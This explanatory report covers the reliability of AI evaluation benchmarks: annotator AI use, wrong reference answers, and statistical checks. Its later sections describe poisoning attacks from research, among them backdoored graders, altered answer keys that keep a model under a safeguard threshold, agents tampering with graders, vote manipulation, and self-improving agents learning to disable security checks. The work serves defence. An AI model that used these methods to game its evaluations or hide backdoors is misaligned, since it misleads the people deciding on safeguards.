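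All of these methods risk false accusations, as canary strings do. If 80 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others, about 42% of the people it flags did not use AI. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written responses, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment. Having someone else relabel a flagged annotator's items would be fairer and more useful to a commissioner.

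Screen monitoring is harder to evade, though annotators can still get around it by using a phone next to the computer. Xu and Malkin consider recording a last resort because of the loss of privacy. Some vendors already require monitoring. A feature by 虎嗅网 describes a writer who had to accept a background check and install monitoring software to work for Mercor. Recordings of work on a confidential benchmark also contain its test items, so a commissioner should ask where the vendor keeps the recordings.

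Prevention is cheaper but only partly effective. In the second 2023 study, asking workers directly not to use a language model and making copying harder cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Workers who got the direct request also wrote slightly worse summaries. Blocking copy and paste also removes the best evidence of cheating. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

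Asking people afterwards whether they used AI doesn't work well. Only 11 of the 31 workers against whom the 2023 researchers had strong evidence admitted using it. Asking works better on AI agents that fill in forms by themselves. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, agents based on Claude and Perplexity nearly always reported themselves when asked, and Claude's refused all 30 times when the survey told participants not to use AI. A vendor's annotators could instruct an agent to lie, so asking is useful mainly against people who haven't tried hard to hide their AI use.

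## Wrong reference answers and the checks that find them

Wrong reference answers can come from annotators who copy from chatbots, and also from specialists who make mistakes when writing their own questions. On very hard tests, specialists have made far more mistakes than the organisers expected.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which scores one point if it matches the reference answer and zero otherwise. A model that solves a problem correctly therefore scores zero if the reference answer is wrong.

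When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, it said that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% were either corrected or removed.

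Sampling luck can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Even if the first sample had contained only 20 problems, the chance of drawing at most one faulty problem would have been about 3 in 10,000. The two counts may define an error differently, but if they don't, the early reviewers missed about seven errors in eight. The time it takes to solve the problems would help explain this. A reviewer with the solution at hand can follow a plausible argument fairly quickly, but a real check means solving the problem again.

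Models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by the digital agency Digital Applied. Both results can be explained by assuming that the errors are unrelated to which problems a model can solve. Guessing earns almost nothing on FrontierMath, so a model that can solve a share k of the problems would then score about (1 − e)k, where e is the share of wrong reference answers. The errors would lower every model's score by the same proportion, leaving the ranking unchanged.

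The scores could be very inaccurate. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. If no model could have earned credit for those 19, a perfect model would have scored 62%. On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers,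 then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

The organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models fail 95% of those but only 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 submissions, about 48 faulty and 190 sound questions would pass this filter, raising the faulty share from 5% to 20% before human review. A dangerous-capability test that selects its questions this way would have the same problem.

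*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review of all 2,500 questions by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of specialists then proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The Alibaba team put the other 689 in a separate group because it could not establish whether they were valid.

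Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written explanation, so they don't affect scoring. On questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14% to 52%. Its score on the whole test rose 10 points, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the test. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. As with FrontierMath, the order of the models on the full test hardly changed.

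One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. It asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original reference answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The corrected answer is the theoretical value, exactly 100%. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the dispute over error rates is partly about what counts as an error.

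The rise in scores on the corrected questions may also be somewhat overstated, because disagreement between the models and the reference answer was one sign that a question needed attention. This sign helps find wrong answers that the models reject, but can miss wrong answers that they share. Alibaba also makes two of the tested models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Plus, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

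### What such errors would do to a dangerous-capability test

Wrong reference answers can keep a capable model below the score at which its developer has promised extra safeguards, as in the earlier multiple-choice example. On a benchmark of open-ended questions with FrontierMath's error rate, even a model that could answer every question correctly would score only 58%. A score that levels off at 58% would not look suspicious, because the model would seem to have gaps in its knowledge.

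A threshold based on human experts' scores on the same test is safer. Wrong reference answers lower the experts' scores too, so experts who can answer 70% of the questions score about 41%, and so does a model with the same ability. The comparison is misleading if the experts share the question writers' misconceptions. They then get credit for wrong answers on questions where a better-informed model is marked wrong, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

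Corrections can also cause confusion, because a model's score may jump by 10 points when only the test has changed. If the commissioner has kept the model's responses, it can rescore them against the new answers, but it has to run the model again if a question's wording has changed.

### Gold questions

The commissioner of a behaviour test needs thousands of fairly simple labels, such as whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy, and can borrow its checks from crowdsourcing. The most common check is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the commissioner mixes into an annotator's work. The commissioner uses the annotator's accuracy on gold questions to estimate their accuracy on everything else.

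An annotator's score on gold questions is a rough estimate of their accuracy unless there are many questions. If their true accuracy is p, the standard error of their score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For someone who is 80% accurate, that is 9 percentage points with 20 questions and 4 with 100. If there are two possible labels and annotators must get 14 of 20 gold questions right to pass, about 6% of people who guess at random will pass, and about 9% of people who are 80% accurate will fail.

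Gold questions also tend to be easy, because the commissioner can be sure of the answer only when the case is clear. An annotator's score on gold questions therefore probably overstates their accuracy on borderline cases.

Gold questions can leak just as test items can. If 1,000 annotators each see 20 questions from a pool of 50, each question appears 400 times. Annotators who compare questions will soon recognise the gold ones, and contractors on OpenAI's projects already share examples in Slack channels. Someone who knows the gold answers can score 100% on them and click at random through the rest. The commissioner can check for this by adding new gold questions to every batch and comparing accuracy on the new and old ones. It should also write the questions itself and not tell the vendor which they are, because the vendor wants its annotators to pass.

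A bigger weakness is that gold questions test whether labels are right, not whether a person chose them. Someone who copies from a chatbot that is 90% accurate will pass most tests designed for people. Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the third option, were meant to catch people who weren't reading. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 31 researchers had seen model-written responses despite taking precautions, and 19 of them had used attention checks. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in online surveys.

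A commissioner could instead write gold questions that experts agree on and popular chatbots get wrong. If careful annotators answer 80% correctly and chatbots answer 10% correctly, a ten-question test with a pass mark of five would fail fewer than 1 in 100 careful annotators and pass fewer than 1 in 500 of those who copy from a chatbot. The commissioner would need to replace the questions whenever a better chatbot came out.

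### Majority votes

When nobody knows the answer in advance, several annotators can label the same item, and the majority label becomes the reference answer. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

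Having three people vote on an answer doesn't help if even two of them copy the same chatbot, because those two always outvote the third.

| Annotators, each 80% accurate | Majority is right | All agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 89.6% | 52% |
| Three, two of whom copy the same chatbot | 80% | 68% |
| Three, all of whom copy it | 80% | 100% |
| Five, independent | 94.2% | 33% |
| Five, two of whom copy the same chatbot | 89.6% | 41% |

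Five annotators are no more accurate than three independent ones if two of the five copy answers. Even without copying, the benefit of voting is smaller in practice than in the table, because an ambiguous item will confuse several honest annotators in the same way.

Very high agreement between annotators should make a commissioner suspicious. Three independent annotators who are each 80% accurate all agree on only about half of the items. If a vendor reports that its annotators were unanimous on 95% of difficult policy judgements, the commissioner should ask how the annotators worked.

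### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is also misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 chatbot replies and each mark 50 as violations, but they have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 920 replies, or 92%, although they disagree about most of the replies that either one marked. Two people who each marked 50 replies at random would agree on about 90.5%.

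Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example it is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which describes the two annotators much better than 92% does.

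Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If two independent annotators are each right 90% of the time, on violations and harmless replies alike, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the replies are violations but 0.25 when 5% are. A contract that demands the same kappa for every hazard category would therefore penalise vendors for working on categories where violations are rare. It would also reward copying, since annotators who all paste in the same chatbot's verdicts have a kappa of 1.

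### Estimating the labels and the annotators together

A majority vote counts a careful specialist and a bored clicker equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that weights annotators by how reliable they seem, without needing any gold questions. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors assess the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. The method goes as follows:

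1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses, and estimate how often the annotator gives each label when the true label is a violation and when it is not. Also estimate how common violations are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

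Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

p(k) × π₁(k) × π₂(k) × π₃(k) × …

where p(k) is how common label k is, and πⱼ(k) is the estimated probability that annotator j would give the label they actually gave if the true label were k.

Suppose violations and harmless replies are equally common. An annotator who is 95% accurate calls a reply a violation, and two who are each 60% accurate call it harmless. The odds that it is a violation are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%, yet a majority vote would label it harmless.

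The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, so copying can make it worse than a simple vote. The five annotators in the last row of the table show how this happens, again assuming that the two labels are equally common. In the first round, the two copyists match the majority 89% of the time and each honest annotator matches it 79% of the time. The method therefore gives the copyists more weight, and chooses their label even when all three of the others disagree with them. Further rounds increase their weight until the method rates them as almost perfect. The final labels are then the same as the chatbot's, with an accuracy of 80% instead of the 89.6% from a simple majority vote.

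Before using Dawid and Skene's method, a commissioner should check for copying, for example by testing whether annotators still agree with one another after controlling for a chatbot's labels.

### Questions that only a few people can answer

Votes and gold questions are of little use when only a handful of people can answer a question. The best check is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the reference answer. Two experts who work separately and reach the same long number or chemical structure are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. But at eight hours a problem, solving all 350 FrontierMath problems again would take one mathematician 2,800 hours, well over a year's work.

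Models can help decide which questions the experts should look at first. When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, models' confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 points on average. Unusually low confidence could therefore be a sign of a faulty question, or equally of a hard one.

Checkers cannot always tell whether a reference answer is right. HLE-Verified classes 689 questions as uncertain and records, for each one, the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Among the questions that had not passed the first stage, answers in physics, engineering and the humanities mostly remained uncertain, while checkers could usually decide whether answers in mathematics and biology were right.

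Dropping questions with uncertain reference answers from a dangerous-capability test would make the score look more precise than it is. Suppose 25 of a test's 100 questions have uncertain answers, and a model gets 45 of the other 75 right. Its score on those 75 is 60%, but its true score on the whole test could be from 45% to 70%. A developer deciding on safeguards should use the upper bound of 70%.

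### How many items a commissioner should check

Few commissioners can afford to check every item again. If a share d of the items is faulty, a random sample of n items contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the commissioner needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d)

If 5% of the items are faulty, the commissioner needs to check 59 random items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If 0.5% are faulty, the sample needs to be 598. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same numbers. If 59 random items are all sound, the commissioner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the whole set are faulty.

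The figure of 59 items assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If the checker notices only half of them, the commissioner needs to have 119 items checked. If the checker notices one in eight, as FrontierMath's early reviewers may have done, the number rises to 478. Having an expert solve a few items from scratch can therefore be more useful than having someone skim hundreds.

Finding one fault doesn't show how common faults are. To estimate an error rate of around 25% to within 5 percentage points, the commissioner has to check about 290 items. It also has to draw the sample itself after delivery, because a vendor that knew which items would be checked could take more care over them. Ideally, the sample should include work from every writer. If 20 people wrote a test, a sample of 59 contains only about three items from each, so the check could easily miss one careless writer.

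### Automated auditors

AI models can now do some of this checking. Two teams published general-purpose auditing tools in 2026. Both look for wrong answers and for contradictions between parts of a benchmark.

BenchGuard is the simpler tool. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it for tests in which a model carries out a task on a computer, and describe it in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*. For each task, BenchGuard gives a language model a single prompt containing the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and the description of the computer environment. This language model works through a fixed series of checks and lists the defects it finds, with evidence for each. Ordinary software runs some further checks.

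On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for the drugs' ordinary names, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed.

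The team then tried BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of the 24 (83%), while the best single model found 13 (54%). The 24 issues are a better test than the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, because BenchGuard had found those 12 itself. However, the revised tasks came from Phylo, a company where several of BenchGuard's developers work, although the paper says the experts made their revisions independently of the tool.

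Combining five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor issues. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions, and found five more groups of likely defects. In one task, the reference solution left out two samples, although the instructions didn't tell the model to do so. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not. The whole audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15.

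The other tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), uses two agents (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*). The first downloads a benchmark and organises its files. The second, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, opens each task's files and looks for problems in the instructions, the environment and the scoring. Its main criterion is whether five competent people who saw only the instructions could reliably produce an answer that the scoring would accept. ABA rates a problem as major if even an expert couldn't work out what the test requires, or if the scoring checks for something else. It can also read records of models attempting the task.

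The team ran ABA on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without using records of attempts, and it flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. It flagged 137 of 500 questions (27%) from Humanity's Last Exam. Alibaba's team changed the wording or answer of a similar share, about a quarter, though the two checks may have picked different questions. ABA flagged only 5 of 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, so a hard test can have few errors.

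Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of any field, at 42.2%, but this average is a poor guide to any particular safety test because the category is mixed. It includes BenchmarkCards, a collection of documents that describe benchmarks, where ABA flagged 197 of 200 entries, and a test of methods for cleaning training data, where it flagged 115 of 116. Neither measures how a chatbot behaves. By contrast, ABA found major problems in only 8 of 110 tasks in OS-Harm, which tests whether agents misuse a computer, and in 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval, which tests whether chatbots apply known safety facts to users' questions.

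Some of ABA's findings are also wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major problems it reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Those 56 came from 12 benchmarks that developers use to report capabilities, so ABA's precision on safety tests could be quite different. ABA also misses problems. It found only 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed, even though it had records of models' attempts at the tasks. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without such records, ABA without them caught only about half of the major problems it found with them.

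On the 50 BIXBench tasks, with both tools using Claude Opus 4.6, ABA found 15 of the 24 known issues and BenchGuard found 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Half of ABA's findings matched a known issue exactly, compared with 39% of BenchGuard's. ABA costs more, at about $0.60 a task with the newer model, but auditing a 500-task benchmark would still cost only $200 to $400. At those prices, a commissioner could audit every item a vendor delivers and pay experts to check only the flagged items, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the tool misses.

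This kind of audit is harder for a dangerous-capability test. The auditing model may lack the information to detect a wrong answer about a rare pathogen, or may refuse to discuss the pathogen. If it makes the same error as the person or model that wrote the answer, it will approve the answer. Both teams used commercial models, so auditing a confidential test as they did would leak its questions, reference answers and scoring scripts to a model developer.

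## Poisoned benchmarks: data altered on purpose

Wrong reference answers can also be deliberate. Poisoning means altering data on purpose. An attacker may do this to corrupt the measurement, so that a harmful model gets a reassuring score, or to corrupt the model itself by supplying data that its developer will train on. In the second case, attackers often try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger.

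No real case of a deliberately poisoned benchmark appears to be publicly known. The results below all come from researchers attacking their own copies of models and data. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an altered reference answer looks like an ordinary error. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and a few deliberate errors among them would not have stood out, though nothing suggests there were any.

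### Corrupting the measurement

The simplest attack is to change some reference answers in a dangerous-capability test. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment on this, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, a developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 70%, and its model gets 710 questions right. If someone at the vendor changes the reference answers to 11 of those 710, the score drops to 69.9%. A random check of 59 items would include at least one of the 11 only about half the time.

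It would work better for experts to start with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. A change lowers a model's score only if the model had the right answer, and other strong models will probably have it too. Alibaba's team also looked for this kind of agreement in Humanity's Last Exam.

The grader is a more powerful target, because one change to it can affect thousands of verdicts. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of several AI graders. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later review, calls this the first formal study of the problem. After the researchers altered 10% of the training data for one grader, a safety classifier with a billion parameters, it passed 83% of unsafe texts that contained the trigger, up from 45%. Its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed at 93%, so a normal accuracy check would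 have missed the change.

The researchers also compared attackers with different levels of access, using a larger grader that gave marks from 1 to 5. An attacker who could only plant texts on the web hardly changed how often the attacker's own model got the top mark. A malicious annotator, who could alter both texts and labels in a random tenth of the data, raised that rate by 10 to 71 percentage points, depending on the trigger. An attacker who could also choose which examples to alter raised it by 58 to 94 points.

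MLCommons trains AILuminate's graders on annotators' labels, so a malicious annotator is a relevant threat. The attack would be harder there, though, because the tested model has to produce the trigger, and the annotator would probably need help from the model's developer. Each label also depends on a majority of three annotators. If a tenth of the annotators worked for the attacker and MLCommons assigned them at random, they would have a majority on less than 3% of responses. That might still be enough, since the attacker who could choose which examples to alter got the top mark 81% of the time after altering only 1% of the data.

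Tong and colleagues also found an easy defence. They averaged the weights of two graders trained from the same base model, and the attacker's model no longer got any top marks, even though both graders contained the backdoor. The merged grader was no less accurate on clean responses. This worked on models with about 7 billion parameters, but an attacker who expected it might find a way around it.

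If the tested model is an agent with access to files, it may be able to alter the grader by itself. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), scripted attempts to do this failed once the researchers locked the grader. The lock did not stop leaks of test data, and a separate measure that blocked the leaks left the grader exposed, so a commissioner needs both defences.

Rankings based on people's votes can be corrupted without changing any items or answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with over 100,000 recorded votes from LMArena, a site where users compare replies from two anonymous models. Each model's score depends on how strong its opponents are, so a dishonest vote between two rivals can change a third model's score. Adding false votes equal to a tenth of the total moved some models up by as many as 20 places, while gains of two or three places required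 less than 2%. The study didn't attack the live site, whose own checks might have caught some of the false votes. The rankings also measure which replies people prefer, not how safe they are. But a vendor's annotators could manipulate a safety ranking in the same way if they compared models' replies for harmfulness and could tell which model was which.

### Poisoned data that raises benchmark scores

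Corrupting a model is harder, because a developer has to choose to train on the attacker's data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how a higher benchmark score could give a developer a reason to do so. Most backdoor attacks are designed only to preserve the model's normal performance, which helps hide the backdoor but gives developers no reason to use the data. A developer may well try several datasets and keep the one that raises the score most, and that could be the poisoned one.

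The researchers therefore used two measures:

benchmark gain = score after training − score before training

attack success rate = share of new inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants

An attack counted as successful only if the gain was positive and the success rate was high. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B with three benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and TweetEval tests whether a model can identify the sentiment of a tweet. FalseReject is the closest to a safety test because it measures whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Its backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use, so a dataset that seemed to reduce needless refusals would have taught the model to refuse some of the people who most needed an answer.

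The poisoned share was 2% for FalseReject, 5% for MMLU and 10% for TweetEval. The table shows the range of results across the three benchmarks and two models for each of five scenarios.

| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Benchmark gain (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That training data | 2–37 | 92–100% |
| Test items | The test items | 19–53 | 87–100% |
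| Test items | Rewritten test items | 19–43 | 94–100% |
| Test items | Rewritten items, minus those too similar to the originals | 17–42 | 90–100% |
| Both | The training data | 15–47 | 82–100% |

The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time. The backdoor also survived when a language model rewrote the test items and a filter removed rewrites worded too much like the originals. Rewriting completely removed some kinds of trigger, but not those that were part of an item's meaning or layout.

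The first row is the most relevant to an honest developer, who would not train on test items. In that scenario, the gain on MMLU was only 2 to 4 points. Training on the test itself produced the biggest gains, but a small model that suddenly scored 99% on MMLU would make most people suspicious. In the last row, the researchers deliberately added a clue to the wording of both the training data and the test, similar to the shortcuts that careless writers leave by accident.

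The gains are also weak evidence on whether poisoned data would beat a competitor's clean data. For MMLU and TweetEval, Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training. For FalseReject, they compared it with a model trained only on general data. They did not compare it with a model trained on a clean version of the same dataset. In the first scenario, the gain shrank as the share of poison grew, so a clean dataset of otherwise equal quality should improve a model more. A vendor could still make up the difference with a lower price or better clean examples.

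The study's main experiments were also limited to models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each combination only once. They did not measure whether real developers would adopt the data. That decision would depend on the vendor's reputation and the developer's own rules as well as the score.

The attack was much weaker under preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses where one is marked as better. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the success rate reached 30% on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 7% on one with 7 billion. Both models learned to favour the attacker's response in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. The researchers tested only one backdoor this way, so preference training isn't necessarily safe.

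A larger model would not necessarily be safer either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Leading models are much larger, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for them.

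A vendor that sells training data and also writes the benchmark has the same access as the attacker in the last row. A vendor that writes only the benchmark can influence the model only if the developer trains on the test items or on text derived from them. Keeping test items out of the training data therefore helps protect the developer against this attack by such a vendor, as well as against inflated scores.

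### Coding agents that improve themselves against a benchmark

A poisoned benchmark can also corrupt an AI system without changing the model inside it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) demonstrated this on coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, reviews a record of how it did, and rewrites its own instructions or tools to do better. Roesner and Kohno tested three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. They knew of nobody using these systems for production code, and of no earlier demonstration of the whole attack.

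The researchers' main poisoned benchmark had five small programming tasks, which the agent could pass only by turning off a standard security check on web connections. Turning it off can be reasonable on a private test server, but on the open web it lets an attacker intercept the connection. After each agent had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each. Turning off the check was unnecessary and dangerous in all ten.

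They then let some of the corrupted agents keep improving themselves on other benchmarks to see whether the unsafe behavior would disappear. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were unsafe at each stage.

| System and model | After the poisoned benchmark | After a clean version | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark aimed at this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, Qwen3.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
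| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt, Qwen3.5 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |

Agents that had only used the clean version wrote no unsafe solutions. The clean version did not fix a corrupted agent because the unsafe instruction did not lower the agent's score, so removing it earned no reward. Roesner and Kohno had added a task on this flaw to the general security benchmark, but its wording often failed to trigger the unsafe behavior. Only a benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison made much difference. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction completely, while SICA kept a milder version of it.

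The attack did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine as released. One of its internal prompts instructs the system to improve its general coding abilities instead of fixing specific issues. Its makers wrote this instruction partly to stop the system from gaming benchmarks, and it seems to have blocked the attack by accident. Roesner and Kohno had to change the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable code. An attacker who controls only the benchmark could not make that change. Even with the changed prompt, the attack succeeded with only one of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided making unsafe code the default, and gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it.

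Most of the other security flaws the researchers initially tried didn't spread well either. Using what they had learned, they later found two more that partly worked. The attack is therefore possible but unreliable, and its success depends on details the attacker doesn't control.

AI reviewers were not a dependable defence. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers approved the unsafe instructions because the instructions raised the score. Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with a veto on security grounds. It accepted the first unsafe change, and half of the agent's solutions to the ordinary tasks were unsafe. In the next round it required a safer version, and all of the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment, and the flaw was so blatant that conventional code-scanning software should have caught it.

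These were coding benchmarks, but a developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a vendor's safety test gives the vendor similar influence. The developer can avoid this by using the test only to measure the finished agent.

### Filtering the data before training

Wu and colleagues tried two existing filters on their poisoned data, and both failed. One flags inputs to which GPT-2, an old language model, assigns low probability. The other flags examples whose reference answers the trained model still predicts poorly. With false alarms capped at 5%, the GPT-2 filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU items and none of those for the other two benchmarks.

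The filters failed because the poisoned examples looked more normal than the clean ones, so the researchers suggest filtering in the opposite direction. On their data, the reversed second filter would pick out the poisoned example from a pair of one poisoned and one clean at least 97% of the time. It would probably do worse on other data. The poisoned answers were easy to predict partly because they were so alike, and many clean datasets also contain repetitive answers. The reversed first filter might simply detect machine-written text, since the poisoned tweets were machine-written and most of the clean ones came from people.

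Having people read the examples could be more effective. All the poisoned examples in these main experiments had a wrong answer or an unjustified refusal, and they made up 2% to 10% of the data, so a modest random check by competent reviewers should find some. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, leaves out multiple-choice and mathematics tasks on the expectation that poisoned items there would be obvious to both filters and people. Wu and colleagues' results contradict this for the two filters, but their study did not test human reviewers.

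*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack whose poisoned examples look like ordinary questions and answers. Three anomaly detectors mostly failed to find any of them, and even the best one missed more than half.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that is even harder to filter. They told one model to be fond of something, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the thing it was fond of. A second model trained on the remaining answers still picked up the fondness, even when the two models came from different companies.

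The attack survived all 11 data-level defences the researchers tried. One was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, yet it flagged less than 6% of the examples. Rewriting every answer helped only somewhat. After training on the rewritten pro-UK data, GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite 44% of the time, compared with 50% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. The same kinds of filter caught older, cruder attacks, so they are still worth using.

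In most of these experiments, the researchers poisoned the whole dataset. That would be realistic for a dataset that a commissioner or developer buys from a single vendor, but not for data from the web. The attack changed a model's preferences, but the researchers did not test whether it could make a model more willing to help with something dangerous. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data.

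A buyer might instead train a small model on a vendor's data and see whether it misbehaves. This test can also miss poison, because some poison works only when mixed with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to speak German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written in response to other prompts and without the instructions to speak German. With this addition, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

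The model may not have been able to tell at first whether the German went with the task or with the name. The clean lists would then have shown that the task alone did not call for German, so the model connected German with the name. In a test more relevant to safety, examples of a model gaming its evaluation had little effect by themselves. Mixing them with clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 7% to 16%, but only under the system prompt that had accompanied the bad examples. These experiments, which used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, suggest that a buyer should test a vendor's data together with the data it will be mixed with.

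### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If a filter misses the poisoned data, someone may still find the backdoor by testing the model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with known backdoors, to measure how well such testing works. Some of the models labelled harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present, which is what an attacker would want from a poisoned grader.

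Three automated methods searched for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. They found ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safety training) but never the actual trigger. Trying about 24,000 words and word fragments one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list and tried each candidate in the right position, so a real tester would have a much harder job. No method found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, so unusual weakness to jailbreaks is a reason to investigate further.

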